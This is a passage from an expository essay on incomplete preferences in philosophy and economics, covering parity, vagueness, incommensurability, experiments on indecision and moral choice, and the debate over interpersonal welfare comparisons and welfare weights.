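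Jitendranath (2016), in *Hard Choices*, offers a more direct reply based on Sen's two kinds of incompleteness. If ignorance caused a gap, more facts or deeper reflection would close it, as they would for two lotteries whose odds we do not yet know. Ignorance therefore cannot explain a gap that remains when the chooser has full access to the facts. But an epistemicist denies that Ashraf has full access. On Schulz's version of the view, there is a fact about how saving Nineveh compares with saving the thousand, but Ashraf cannot discover it through any amount of reflection.

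### Lacking a common unit

We can rank Texas and Idaho by size because area is measured in units. People also often rank things that share no unit, as Sen pointed out with the bananas and apples. So the lack of a shared unit for careers, cities and human lives doesn't by itself explain why some of them cannot be ranked.

To rank two options, people need to know only which is better, but with a common unit they could also say by how much. Philosophers have added to the confusion between ranking and measuring by using "incommensurable" in two senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some use it for pairs that can be ranked but not measured on one scale, and others for pairs in which neither option is better and the two are not equally good.

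Conversely, people can have a unit and still be unable to rank the options. Anyone looking at Katz's two shapes without an instrument is in that position, and so are the government advisers comparing policies P and Q. Each value of w from 1/2 to 2 converts group B's gains into group A's units, but different values in that range can give different rankings of the policies.

People most often propose money as the unit for comparing unlike things, but Raz argues that using it for some things would be a mistake. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thinks this is partly because being a companion involves refusing to weigh companionship against money. "Belief in incommensurability is itself a qualification for having certain relations", he writes. He does not think that companionship is worth more than money, since that would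 mean anyone who took the money was acting against reason. On this account, a husband who tried to find the correct price would have misunderstood his marriage, and more inquiry would not help him.

Chang objects that Raz makes unrankability depend on which social conventions a person has joined. A further difficulty is that an epistemicist can accept Raz's explanation of why a good husband declines to make the comparison and still hold that the comparison has an answer. Still, Raz's example suggests that people may have good reasons to stop inquiring that have nothing to do with whether an answer exists.

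### "Better" as a vague word

The philosopher John Broome thinks that both sides have misdescribed these cases. As Piggins and Salles explain, he imagines a chain of increasingly impressive churches, from a plain gospel chapel in Stoke Pewsey to St Peter's in Rome, and compares each with Stonehenge. The chapel is less impressive than Stonehenge and St Peter's is more impressive. Between them is a zone of churches, such as Salisbury Cathedral, and Broome believes there is no determinate answer to whether these are more impressive than Stonehenge. No church in this zone can be exactly as impressive as Stonehenge. If one were, every church above it would be more impressive than Stonehenge and every church below it would be less impressive, so the zone would contain only that church. Broome also suggests that the zone is wider when the things compared are less alike.

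A believer in unrankable pairs could agree so far. Broome disagrees with them about the edges of the zone. Suppose that inside it both "the church is more impressive" and "Stonehenge is more impressive" are simply false. As we move up the chain, the first statement eventually becomes true. It would be strange if one extra carving made the difference, so near the upper edge there should be churches for which the first statement is neither true nor false, while the second is still false. Broome then applies what he calls the collapsing principle: if it is false that y is more impressive than x, and not false that x is more impressive than y, then x is more impressive than y. By this principle, the doubtful churches would be more impressive than Stonehenge, and the edge would be sharp. Broome concludes that if the edge really is blurred, the statements inside the zone cannot be false. They are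 neither true nor false, because "more impressive" is vague, and "better" is vague in the same way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics have produced many counterexamples to the collapsing principle. Other philosophers reach Broome's conclusion on grounds of simplicity. We already accept that words have borderline cases, and if borderline cases of "better" can account for the hard comparisons, there is no need to believe in unrankable pairs as well.

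Chang replies that we may settle a borderline case arbitrarily, unlike a comparison of Mozart's creativity with Michelangelo's. Suppose Herbert is borderline bald, and Jack has to put him in either the "bald" pile or the "not bald" pile when nothing depends on the result. Jack may as well toss a coin, and if Jill puts Herbert in the other pile, they don't really disagree. But if Jack decides that Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo and Jill decides that he was not, they do disagree, and each can argue with the other.

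A defender of vagueness might compare the possible ways of weighing originality, skill and so on with the ways of making "bald" precise. Chang answers that people also really disagree about the weights. This seems right about welfare weights. If an official set w at 0.9 by tossing a coin, and so ranked P above Q, members of group B could reasonably complain that the official had not considered how much their gains matter.

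Even so, Chang may be wrong about where the difference between "better" and "bald" lies. Governments argue at length about where to draw the poverty line because benefits depend on it, even though "poor" is plainly vague. Chang can set such arguments aside because Jack and Jill's sorting has no practical consequences. But comparisons of justice nearly always have practical consequences, so it is hard to know whether people would still argue about w if no policy depended on it.

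Philosophers also disagree about what vagueness is. Some hold that baldness ends at an exact number of hairs, which we cannot know. Halstead argues that if they are right, the options in small-improvement cases are comparable, and Broome's view becomes a version of the ignorance view. Halstead also sees it as an advantage of this version that it can account for "higher-order hard cases", in which people find it hard to say whether a comparison is hard.

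### Options on a par

Chang proposes that two options can compare in four ways, and that philosophers have overlooked one of them. Besides being better, worse or equally good, one option can be "on a par" with another. Options on a par are comparable, although neither is better and they are not equally good.

The main argument for parity compares Mozart, Michelangelo and Talentlessi, an invented sculptor who is very bad. It assumes that the small-improvement test works for the two great artists, so that neither is more creative and they are not equally creative. Talentlessi is comparable with Mozart, because he is much less creative. We can imagine a series of sculptors from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo, each slightly better than the last in a single respect. Chang doubts that such a small change could take us from a sculptor who is comparable with Mozart to one who is not. If it can't,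 every sculptor in the series is comparable with Mozart, including Michelangelo. Since none of the three familiar relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, there must be a fourth.

This argument closely resembles the ancient paradox of the heap, in which someone argues that removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, and ends up calling a single grain a heap. Piggins and Salles point out that if "comparable with Mozart" is vague, Chang's argument is another version of the paradox. Chang suggests that "comparable" is not vague, because things cannot be more or less comparable, but concedes that this may not be decisive. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, concludes that no argument of this type is likely to defend parity effectively, but finds Chang's case against the ignorance view convincing.

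Chang also restricts the argument to cases where we compare options by weighing one consideration against another. The argument fails under the Pareto criterion, for example. If two people have welfare levels of 10 and 9 in one situation and 9 and 10 in another, that criterion cannot rank the situations. If the first person's level in the second situation rises from 9 to 10, the second situation becomes better, so a small change has made the two comparable.

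Sen's range rule behaves the same way. Policy Q gives group A a gain of 4. If we increase that gain to 6.99, Q still scores slightly less than P when w is 1/2, so the two policies remain unranked. If we add another 0.01, bringing the gain to 7, Q does at least as well as P at every admissible weight and better at most of them, so Q ranks above P. Unlike the Pareto criterion, however, the range rule balances one group's gains against the other's, so it is unclear whether Chang's argument should apply to it.

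The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz proposes a different definition of parity, which gives a clearer result. Under his definition, two options are on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either one to the other. If every w from 1/2 to 2 is a reasonable weight, then one person may reasonably prefer P and another may prefer Q, so the policies are on a par. An adviser who followed Sen might call the same pair unrankable.

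### What each account predicts about further inquiry

The accounts disagree about what the lawyer-clarinettist would find if she went on investigating her two careers.

| Account | How the careers compare | What further inquiry would do |
|---|---|---|
| Removable ignorance (Katz) | One is better, or they are equally good | Usually reveal which |
| Irremovable ignorance (Schulz) | One is better, or they are equally good | Possibly never reveal which |
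| Unrankability (Raz) | Neither is better, and they are not equally good | Confirm the gap |
| Vagueness (Broome) | It is indeterminate which is better | Add facts without settling the answer |
| Parity (Chang) | They are on a par | Establish that they are on a par |

All five accounts allow inquiry to change her mind if it uncovers something important. If she learns that the orchestra is about to close, she will rank law above music. The accounts differ over what happens once she knows the important facts. Broome would compare her to someone who has counted every hair on Herbert's head and still cannot say whether he is bald. She could end the indeterminacy by deciding to use "better career" in a more exact sense, but she would not be discovering which career is better. Derek Parfit, who defended a relation similar to parity, called the imprecision in such comparisons "part of what we would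 know if we knew the full facts". He would expect her to end up knowing how the careers compare, even though neither was better.

Vagueness does not fit either of Sen's kinds of incompleteness well. When there are no more facts or arguments to find, the gap is not tentative. But it is not assertive in Sen's 2016 sense either, because it is not false that one career is at least as good as the other. Parity comes closer to an assertive gap. If two careers are on a par, neither is at least as good as the other, and someone can reach and defend that conclusion. Chang would add only that the careers have been successfully compared.

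If a gap remains after a great deal of inquiry, that is evidence against Katz's optimism about that pair, but it is consistent with every other row of the table. If the advisers study groups A and B for ten more years and still cannot narrow the range of w, they will have good reason to expect the gap between P and Q to last. But they still won't know whether there is a correct weight that they have failed to find.

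## Telling the two kinds apart in people's choices

Suppose the lawyer-clarinettist has to decide by Friday and chooses law. Her choice does not reveal whether she ranked law above music, found the two equally good or could not rank them. Danan (2005) explains in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that a person with complete preferences could make any forced choice that a person with incomplete preferences makes. A forced choice between two options therefore hides both tentative and assertive gaps, and researchers can observe a gap only if they let people do something other than choose.

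### Keeping both options or giving one up

Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde (2020), in *On the aversion to incomplete preferences*, proposed a way to observe whether a gap in a person's ranking is assertive or tentative. They consider someone who will later choose between x and y, and ask whether she would now prefer to keep both options or have only one. Economists use the word "menu" for the set of options she will choose from.

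In Arlegi and colleagues' model, a person comparing two options is in one of three positions. She may be sure that one is better. She may be unable to rank them now but expect to do so before she has to choose, which represents tentative incompleteness. Or she may be unable to rank them and not expect that to change, which represents assertive incompleteness. Each position leads to a different pattern of preferences over menus.

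| How she sees x and y | Both options, or only x? | Both options, or only y? |
|---|---|---|
| x is better | No preference | Prefers both |
| Gap she expects to close | Prefers both | Prefers both |
| Gap she does not expect to close | Prefers only x | Prefers only y |

The patient who is waiting for test results before she ranks an operation against a trip abroad fits the middle row. She would keep both bookings, because the results might favour either one. Someone who expects to be no better able to rank the options later gains nothing from keeping the second one. In the model, such a person also dislikes facing a pair she cannot rank, so she would be happier with either option alone than with both. This distinguishes her from someone avoiding temptation. A dieter may prefer a menu of only salad to a menu of salad and cake, but he doesn't also prefer a menu of only cake to the menu with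 both.

The bottom row of the table depends on the assumption that facing an unrankable pair is unpleasant. Without that discomfort, someone with an assertive gap would not mind whether she had one option or both. People who judge two options equally good don't mind either, so her gap would look like indifference. Arlegi and colleagues also assume that people do not value having a choice for its own sake. If Ashraf wants the decision about Nineveh to remain his, however awful it is, he will prefer to keep both options, and his gap will look tentative.

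People can also find a choice unpleasant when they have no assertive gap. Arlegi and colleagues mention the novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a prisoner at Auschwitz has to choose which of her two children will die. She would surely have preferred not to be given the choice. But if she judges her children's claims equal, as the mother of the twins does, she has no gap. The model excludes this case through the assumption that nobody is certain that two options are equally good. A person might also give up an option to avoid thinking about it, even though a little thought would have closed the gap.

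A further difficulty is that the model sorts gaps by whether the person expects them to close before she has to choose, while Sen's distinction is about whether they could close at all. If the patient's test results will arrive a week after she has to decide, the model puts her in the same row as Ashraf, although her gap is plainly tentative. The model also puts the officials who will never know which nuclear waste site is safer in that row. Hualde Vidaurre (2022), in *Aversion to choice and other choice attitudes*, illustrates the importance of timing with a variation on the novel in which each child has eaten a mushroom omelette that might be poisonous. Sophie would then want to keep both options until she saw which child fell ill.

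With more than two options, a new option might have a tentative gap with one item on the menu, which is a reason to add it, and an assertive gap with another, which is a reason to leave it out. Arlegi and colleagues offer two rules for such cases. Under the stricter rule, a single assertive gap makes the menu worse, however many tentative gaps there are. Under the more lenient rule, the new option makes the menu worse only if it has an assertive gap with every maximal option already there. For example, a vegetarian who cannot rank chicken against turkey is not bothered when a restaurant adds turkey to its menu, because she would not order either.

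*Attitudes toward choice with incomplete preferences* (Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde, 2022) reports a later experiment on whether people's attitudes to menus depend on pairs of options they can't rank, and on when they become able to rank them. As the paper's model predicts, the same person can like having more options on one menu but not on another, depending on her preferences over the options. But the experiment also found some evidence that people judge a menu as a whole by rule of thumb. If so, a preference for a shorter menu may have little to do with whether any particular pair on it is rankable.

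### Paying to wait

Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, tested the idea that people with gaps in their preferences will want to postpone their choices. They recruited people for two sessions and offered them a choice between a sure gain and a lottery with two equally likely prizes. Participants could commit at the first session or wait until the second. Since people might wait just because waiting was free, Danan and Ziegelmeyer added a small bonus for committing at the first session. Anyone who still waited gave up money to keep both options.

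They concluded that preferences were "significantly incomplete". They measured incompleteness as the range of sure amounts that a person could not rank against a lottery, divided by the difference between the lottery's two prizes. Suppose a lottery pays $10 or $20. If someone prefers the lottery to any sure amount below $13, prefers any sure amount above $15 to the lottery, and cannot rank the amounts in between, her score is 2/10, or 0.2. A person with complete preferences scores zero. The average score was clearly above zero and about the same for riskier and safer lotteries.

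This method should detect tentative gaps and miss assertive ones, because a person who is convinced that two options can't be ranked has no reason to pay for more time to rank them. The participants already knew the prizes and the odds, so those who paid presumably hoped that reflection would help, or that they would learn something about their own needs. But paying to wait shows at most that a person hopes her gap will close, and it may still be there at the second session. Some people will also pay to put off an unpleasant decision even if they don't expect it to get easier.

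Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues used a similar method with real goods. Participants chose between headsets and could pay a small cost to defer their choice to the end of the experiment, which 35 per cent did. Participants who had this option made more coherent choices than people who had to choose at once. This suggests that some forced choices are close to guesses, but it doesn't show how many of the people who deferred would have reached a settled ranking with more time.

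### Choosing to randomize

Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, let participants leave a choice to chance. Participants compared a bet whose odds they did not know with a series of lotteries that had the same prizes and known odds. They could choose the bet, the lottery or a 50–50 mixture of the two (Karni and Vierø 2022, *Comparative Incompleteness*).

A lottery gets steadily better as the chance of winning rises, so a person with complete preferences can be indifferent between the lottery and the bet at only one point. If she chooses the mixture when the lottery's chance of winning is 35 per cent, and again at 40 and 45 per cent, indifference cannot fully explain her choices. She may like the mixture as a hedge against the unknown odds, but then she should be willing to pay a little to keep it. Cettolin and Riedl found that about half the participants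 chose the mixture several times and sometimes refused to pay for it, and that neither mistakes nor a distorted sense of probability could explain this pattern.

The experiment is good evidence that people have gaps, but it could not distinguish temporary gaps from lasting ones. Someone with a temporary gap who has run out of time may as well toss a coin, and the same is true of someone who thinks the options are unrankable and either choice is acceptable. The participants did not know the odds, which suggests that information could have closed many of these gaps. To find out, the researchers would have had to tell the participants the odds and ask them again.

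Randomizing is also an unreliable sign of a gap unless researchers exclude other motives as carefully as Cettolin and Riedl did. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) attribute deliberate randomizing to indifference, hedging and incomplete preferences. Their paper *Difficult Decisions* identifies the choices under uncertainty that are consistent with broad classes of complete preferences, so that any other choice reveals an inability to rank.

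### Measuring how incomplete a ranking is

Karni and Vierø define separate measures for gaps that come from beliefs and gaps that come from tastes. Suppose a bet pays $10 if it rains tomorrow. A woman prefers this bet to any lottery with less than a 30 per cent chance of paying $10, and she prefers any lottery with more than a 50 per cent chance to the bet. She cannot rank the bet against the lotteries in between, so her measure of belief incompleteness, which reflects how unsure she is about the rain, is 0.5 minus 0.3, or 0.2.

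One measure of taste incompleteness uses a lottery with known odds. If a person cannot rank the lottery against sure amounts from $7 to $9, the measure is $2, the width of that range. Since she knows the odds, it reflects how unsure she is about the risk she is willing to take. Another measure uses the sure amounts she cannot rank against a bet on rain, so it combines her uncertainty about taking risks with her uncertainty about the chance of rain.

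These measures help with our question because they can show a gap shrinking before it closes. A reliable weather forecast might reduce the woman's belief measure from 0.2 to 0.05, which would mean that most of that gap was tentative. The forecast would not change her taste measure, but that might shrink if she thought harder about risk. A single measurement, however precise, would show only the width of each gap.

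### Answering "I don't know"

The simplest method is to ask people whether they can rank two options, but they may have little reason to answer carefully. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, found a way to reward careful answers. Their 639 online participants compared gambles on whether Merriam-Webster's word of the day three days later would be a verb. One gamble paid $2 for a verb and $14 for anything else. Participants could rank one gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or say they did not know how they ranked them.

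Some participants received a bonus based on gambles they had not been asked about. The researchers used each person's answers to estimate which of these gambles she would prefer, ignoring every comparison where she had answered "I don't know". Participants therefore had a reason to rank a pair only when they trusted their judgment.

Thirty-nine per cent of participants reported at least one gap, and those who did reported an average of 3.3 in 50 comparisons. Participants as a whole reported gaps in only about 3 per cent of comparisons. They do not seem to have confused gaps with ties. When asked to compare a gamble with itself, 93 per cent reported a tie and fewer than 1 per cent said they did not know. Participants also tended to report ties between similar gambles and gaps between very different ones.

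Nielsen and Rigotti then asked whether the gaps came from uncertainty about the odds. Among people who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43 per cent reported a gap, compared with 36 per cent of those who were sure. They also recruited two new groups of about 150 people each and told them the exact odds, which were one third for one group and one half for the other. In these new groups, 37 per cent still reported a gap, almost the same as before.

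This experiment comes closer than the others to testing whether information closes gaps, and it suggests that most of these gaps were not due to people not knowing the odds. Nielsen and Rigotti attribute them mainly to imprecise tastes. Such gaps need not be assertive, because a person who is unsure how much risk she likes may find out by thinking about it overnight. The researchers also compared different groups of people, so they did not observe whether anyone's gap closed.

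Another version of the experiment withheld information from 200 new participants by replacing some of the payments with symbols and writing others as complicated sums. The share of people reporting at least one gap rose to 76 per cent. In one comparison, 51 per cent said they did not know how they ranked the gambles. Telling them that the hidden amounts were $2 and $5 would have closed this gap, because they could then have worked out that the gambles differed only if the word was a verb, in which case one paid $4 and the other paid $3.

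These participants gave the same answer as people who knew everything about their gambles and still could not rank them. "I don't know how I rank" the gambles is also a strange answer for someone with an assertive gap, such as Ashraf, who thinks he does know how his two options compare. A better questionnaire could let people say that they need more facts, that they need more time, or that they have finished thinking and the pair is unrankable. They might be wrong, but their answers would show which kind of gap they believe they have.

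### Who should get the kidney?

People choosing between small gambles rarely face the conflicts of value that Sen had in mind. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked participants to make a harder choice, between two patients who both needed the only available kidney. Participants considered 15 pairs of patients and knew each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. One group of 62 could answer that they would flip a coin, while another of 60 had to choose a patient.

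The first group chose the coin in 275 of 930 answers, or about 30 per cent. If people flipped a coin only when they thought the patients had equal claims, we would expect them to split about evenly when they had to choose. Splitting the first group's coin flips evenly gives the more popular patient in each pair 77 per cent of the votes, but that patient got 83 per cent in the group without a coin. Ignoring the coin flips gives 89 per cent. McElfresh and colleagues found that both the 77 and 89 per cent figures differed from 83 per cent by more than chance would explain.

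We can estimate from these numbers that, if the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71 per cent of the people who chose the coin would have voted for the more popular patient. Many of them were therefore probably leaning towards one patient.

McElfresh and colleagues consider several reasons why participants might ask for a coin flip. The two patients may seem too similar, both or neither may seem very deserving, or each may have the stronger claim in some respect. The last reason is closest to Ashraf's situation. Psychologists have also found that people facing moral choices often do not want to "play god". Some participants may have thought a coin flip was the fairest method because it gives both patients a chance. They would then have no gap in their rankings, since they would rank flipping the coin above choosing either patient themselves.

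Even when a coin flip reflects a conflict of values, it does not show whether the conflict will last. A participant who cannot weigh one patient's youth against another's children might reach a view after an hour's discussion. She might also want to know how many years each patient would gain from the kidney, which the survey did not tell her. Offering the coin again after the discussion, or with that fact added, would be a better test.

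### The same question on another day

A person who chooses patient A on Monday and patient B on Thursday may still be able to rank them. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) note that economists often treat such changes, in choices between risky options, as evidence against stable and complete preferences. Nielsen and Rigotti had participants compare the same gambles twice, once with the option to answer "I don't know" and once without it. When participants ranked one gamble higher in the first version, they chose the other gamble in the second version 14 per cent of the time. If every such reversal is counted as a sign of incomplete preferences, the share of people with incomplete preferences rises from 39 to 98 per cent.

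That is probably far too high. Suppose a person has a complete ranking but gives the wrong answer 7.6 per cent of the time, through haste or inattention. If her mistakes are independent, her two answers will differ 14 per cent of the time, even though her ranking has no gaps. Mistakes this frequent are quite plausible in the experiment, where a few comparisons included a gamble that paid more whether or not the word was a verb, and participants failed to rank it higher in 11 per cent of cases.

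Careless mistakes should be spread fairly evenly over the questions, but the reversals were not. People reversed themselves most often on the questions where other people most often answered "I don't know" (the correlations were 0.83 and 0.80 for the two sets of comparisons). These questions were evidently harder. People may have had gaps in their rankings there without realising it, as Nielsen and Rigotti suspect, or they may have had a ranking and made more mistakes in applying it. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out random variation in people's choices.

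Two studies of kidney allocation followed people's answers for longer. Boerstler and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, ran experiments with 30 and 82 people, who chose between patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Some pairs of patients appeared in every session. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), 404 people gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions, and six pairs appeared twice in every session. In both studies, answers were unstable enough to cause problems for anyone who treats a single answer as a person's settled view, including developers who train AI systems on such answers.

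Repeating a question within a session is helpful because people are unlikely to change their moral views in a few minutes. The possible explanations for a changed answer lead us to expect different patterns:

| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Noise, such as misreading or inattention | Answers change about as often within a session as between sessions |
| A changed mind | Answers change between sessions and then stay changed |
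| Unsettled values | Answers go back and forth, mainly on pairs the person finds hard |

The patterns can overlap. People also make more mistakes when two patients have nearly equal claims, and these mistakes can look like unsettled values. A researcher could partly separate mistakes from unsettled values with the small-improvement test, by making one patient's claim slightly stronger and seeing whether the person now consistently favours that patient or keeps going back and forth.

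None of these patterns identifies an assertive gap. Ashraf thinks he may choose either the city or the thousand people, so he could choose differently on different days without changing his mind or making a mistake. He could also decide to always save lives in such cases, perhaps because his allies need to know what he will do. His choices would then be consistent, but he would still believe that neither option was at least as good as the other.

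## Why welfare weights come as a range

The government's advisers could defend any weight on group B's gains from 1/2 to 2, which left policies P and Q unranked. To tell whether that gap is tentative or assertive, we need to know why they could not settle on one weight. They may lack facts about how people in the two groups live. They may doubt that any fact fixes how one person's welfare compares with another's. They may not have decided how much priority worse-off people deserve. Or each adviser may have an exact weight in mind, but they disagree about which weight is right.

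A single weight can be a range for several of these reasons at once. Suppose that the policies pay out money and that group B consists of people with a disabling illness. The weight w on their gains is then the product of two numbers. The first, k, is how much welfare a pound brings to someone in group B compared with someone in group A. The illness may make money less useful, so k might be anywhere from 1/2 to 1. The second, p, is how much a unit of welfare counts when it goes to group B. Its members are worse off, so p might be anywhere from 1 to 2. So w ranges from 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 to 1 × 2 = 2, which is the advisers' range. Sen used a similar case in his Nobel lecture to criticise utilitarians, who fix p at 1 and would therefore give less money to a person whose disability means she gets less out of it.

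The ranking of P and Q reverses at w = 1. If research showed that k is 0.8, w would still range from 0.8 to 1.6, and the policies would stay unranked. Research on k alone could settle the ranking only if k turned out to be exactly 1/2 or exactly 1. Anyone who expects more data about the illness to settle it has probably overlooked p, which also affects w.

### Missing facts about people's lives

Two people have the same income, but one has to pay for kidney dialysis. An official who knows only their incomes cannot say how much more an extra £1,000 would help the person with kidney disease, but seeing the medical bills would narrow the range considerably. Sen mentions dialysis in the lecture and lists other facts that affect what people can do with an income. They include the risk of floods where they live, local crime and disease, and how much their neighbours consume, since a person who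 is poor by local standards may be unable to take part in the life of the community. Economists have estimated such differences from household spending, questionnaires and direct observation of living conditions. Sen grants that each of these methods is easy to criticise.

The British Treasury's estimates of how fast extra consumption loses value run from 1.0 to 1.5, and this uncertainty leads to a range of weights. In the usual formula, if one person has half the income of another, the weight on the poorer person's gains is 2 raised to the power of the estimate, which is between 2 and about 2.8.

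A gap caused by missing facts is tentative as long as someone could collect the facts. If the weight depends on how rich or healthy people will be in 2300, the gap is a permanent information gap, like the one between the two nuclear waste sites.

### Robbins's challenge

Robbins (1932) denied that an official who studies two people's medical bills could work out whose gain is larger, however many facts she had about them. He was criticizing a popular argument for redistribution, which holds that people value extra income less the more they have, so a pound is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, and moving it from rich to poor increases total welfare. Robbins accepted that any one person values extra income less as they get richer, but he rejected the inference that a pound is worth less to a rich person than to a different, poorer person.

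If two observers disagree about whether A prefers one good to another at certain prices, they can ask A or watch what he buys. They can't settle in the same way whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000. A and B may each insist that his own satisfaction is greater, and neither can look into the other's mind. Robbins said that testing their blood would be "a test of blood, not satisfaction". He also imagined someone from another civilisation who claims that his caste gets ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as an inferior caste does. We could call the claim hateful, but we couldn't prove it wrong, nor could we prove that people's capacities for satisfaction are equal.

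Robbins was content for people to keep making such comparisons, but he called them "essentially normative". He thought that Western democracies simply agree to assume, in public finance, that people have equal capacities for satisfaction. Scarantino explains in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science* that Robbins was happy for economists to hold ethical views, just as botanists may have views on garden layout, so long as they did not present them as science. Robbins later called the practical implications of the dispute "very slender" in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*.

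If Robbins is right, research cannot close a gap that comes from not knowing k. But that alone doesn't make the gap assertive, because people could still close it with an ethical judgment, as they do when they agree to treat everyone's capacity for satisfaction as equal.

Robbins rejected comparisons of people's satisfaction partly because societies make different assumptions about it, which he took as evidence that the assumptions are conventions. This evidence is weak, since societies have also disagreed about matters of fact, such as the shape of the earth. The more serious objection is that Robbins was sceptical about only some claims about other minds. The observers may learn A's preferences by asking him, but they can understand his answer only if they assume that his mind works much as theirs do. Sen cites the philosopher Donald Davidson for the point that it is hard to see how we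 could understand much about other people's feelings without comparing them with our own. Such comparisons may be rough, but they are enough to reject the claim about the two castes.

### Harsanyi's psychological laws

The economist John Harsanyi thought that comparisons were difficult because we know too little. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), Harsanyi writes a person's welfare as

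U = V(A, R).

Here A is the person's position, meaning all the resources available to her, and R is a list of the personal characteristics that explain her tastes, which come from her genes, education and experience. V is the set of psychological laws that determine her level of welfare from A and R. People get different amounts of welfare from the same position because their characteristics differ, but the laws are the same for everybody. Anyone who knew V could therefore compare two people's welfare by entering each person's position and characteristics.

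Nobody knows V. We rely on rough personal estimates of it, and Harsanyi expects these to produce significant errors, especially about people whose culture and background are very different from ours, though a mistaken judgment can still be meaningful. In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955), he had already argued that how much factual information we have about individuals determines whether welfare weights have an objective basis. On this view, a range of weights reflects our ignorance of psychology. The gaps it leaves in the ranking are tentative, unless the psychology is beyond our reach, in which case they are permanent information gaps.

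Harsanyi conceded that some comparisons might be impossible. If some people claim to get intense enjoyment from a very esoteric kind of abstract art that I can't enjoy despite my best efforts, I may have no way to tell whether they are enjoying it or deceiving themselves. He thought few moral or political decisions depend on cases like this. That is probably true of tax policy, but less obviously so of arts funding.

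The main objection is that it is unclear how anyone could discover V. Psychologists can find laws that connect people's characteristics with their choices, words and brain activity, but V is supposed to connect those characteristics with welfare.

### What evidence could fix

List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, works out how much different kinds of evidence would establish about such comparisons. Suppose a policy raises Ann's welfare by 3 units and Ben's by 6, on scales that fit all their choices, including choices between lotteries. If we multiply every number on Ann's scale by ten, her gain becomes 30, five times Ben's instead of half. The new scale fits her choices exactly as well as the old one, because they depend only on how her own possible gains compare with one another.

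List then adds richer evidence than anyone is likely to have, such as measurements of facial expression, heartbeat or neural activity that rise with the size of a person's gain. If one of Ann's gains and one of Ben's produced the same reading, we could call those gains equal and use them as a common unit. But a sceptic could reply that Ann feels ten times as much as she shows. The economist William Stanley Jevons made this point long before Robbins, arguing that one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another, and that nobody could ever detect the difference if it applied to all its feelings.

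| Evidence about Ann and Ben | What it establishes about each of them | Does it fix the ratio between their gains? |
|---|---|---|
| Choices between options | The order of the options | No |
| Choices between options and lotteries | How the person's own gains compare in size | No |
| The same choices, plus physical signs of how large a gain is | How the person's own gains compare in size | Only if equal gains produce equal signs in everyone |

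List calls a comparison underdetermined if the evidence is consistent with it but does not imply it. It is indeterminate if, in addition, there is no fact about whether it is correct. It takes a separate argument to get from underdetermination to indeterminacy, though many people infer one directly from the other. The philosopher W. V. Quine, on whom List draws, held that evidence underdetermines physical theories but that there is still a fact about which is true. He thought translation, by contrast, was indeterminate. If speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears, the word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and Quine denied that any further fact decides between such translations.

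Rossi (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of utility*, likewise finds that comparisons treated as factual judgments seem to be either underdetermined or indeterminate. Either would be a problem for officials who hope to learn k from data. If comparisons are underdetermined, there is a fact about Ann and Ben that no evidence can reveal, so the information gap is permanent. If they are indeterminate, there is no such fact and so no missing information, and the question is whether there are good reasons to adopt one comparison over its rivals.

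List thinks there can be reasons to assume that people who behave alike are also alike in ways we can't observe. One reason is simplicity. Harsanyi argued in 1955 that when two people behave alike in every observable way, a hidden difference between them is "a completely gratuitous hypothesis". Davidson imagined a sceptic replying that science gives us no reason to assume a hidden sameness either. List answers that we can adopt the assumption of sameness as a rule of good method without claiming that it is true, much as we take other English speakers to mean "rabbit" by "rabbit".

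Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* relies partly on a similar link between what we can detect and what we cannot. It uses the economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. Counting these increments would give everyone's gains a common unit, provided that an increment is worth the same to everyone.

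List's other method needs no physical evidence. We choose two conditions of life that matter morally, such as deprivation and plenty, and stipulate that moving from one to the other counts as the same gain for everyone. If this move covers 50 units on Ann's scale and 10 on Ben's, one of Ben's units counts as much as five of Ann's. List concludes that comparisons are possible even if they are indeterminate, because people can settle them non-arbitrarily.

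That conclusion is convincing as far as it goes, but there may be several equally reasonable ways to settle a comparison. If we replaced plenty with a comfortable life, the move up from deprivation might cover 24 units for Ann and 8 for Ben, and one of Ben's units would count as three of Ann's rather than five. No evidence about Ann or Ben could settle whether to use plenty or a comfortable life. If neither has the better moral claim, the weight of Ben's units relative to Ann's ranges from 3 to 5. This is probably the best argument that a gap can be assertive even though it seems to be about facts. Broome would call it vagueness instead.

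### Priority for the worse off

Suppose we have settled that Ann's welfare is 20 and Ben's is 10. An official still has to decide how much extra weight a gain to Ben deserves because he is worse off. One common formula gives a small gain to Ben 2^r times the weight of an equal gain to Ann, where r measures aversion to inequality. If r is 0, their gains count equally. If r is 1, Ben's count double, and if r is 2, they count four times as much. If the official can defend any r from 0 to 1, then any weight from 1 to 2 is defensible for Ben.

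The formula has the same shape as the Treasury's, but the Treasury's figure concerns how quickly money loses value as people get richer. Here r applies to welfare itself, and the official can't find it by studying Ann and Ben. She can only consider what she would be willing to approve. For example, if she is sure she would approve a small programme in which Ann loses three units of welfare for every two Ben gains, Ben's weight must be above 1.5.

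The gap is tentative as long as such reflection might still narrow the range. It is assertive if she has been through the arguments and concludes that every remaining degree of priority is equally defensible. Of the four reasons for a range, this one best fits what Sen had in mind with Ashraf. This gap can't come from permanently missing information, because it would remain even if she knew every fact about the people concerned.

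### Four evaluators, no shared weight

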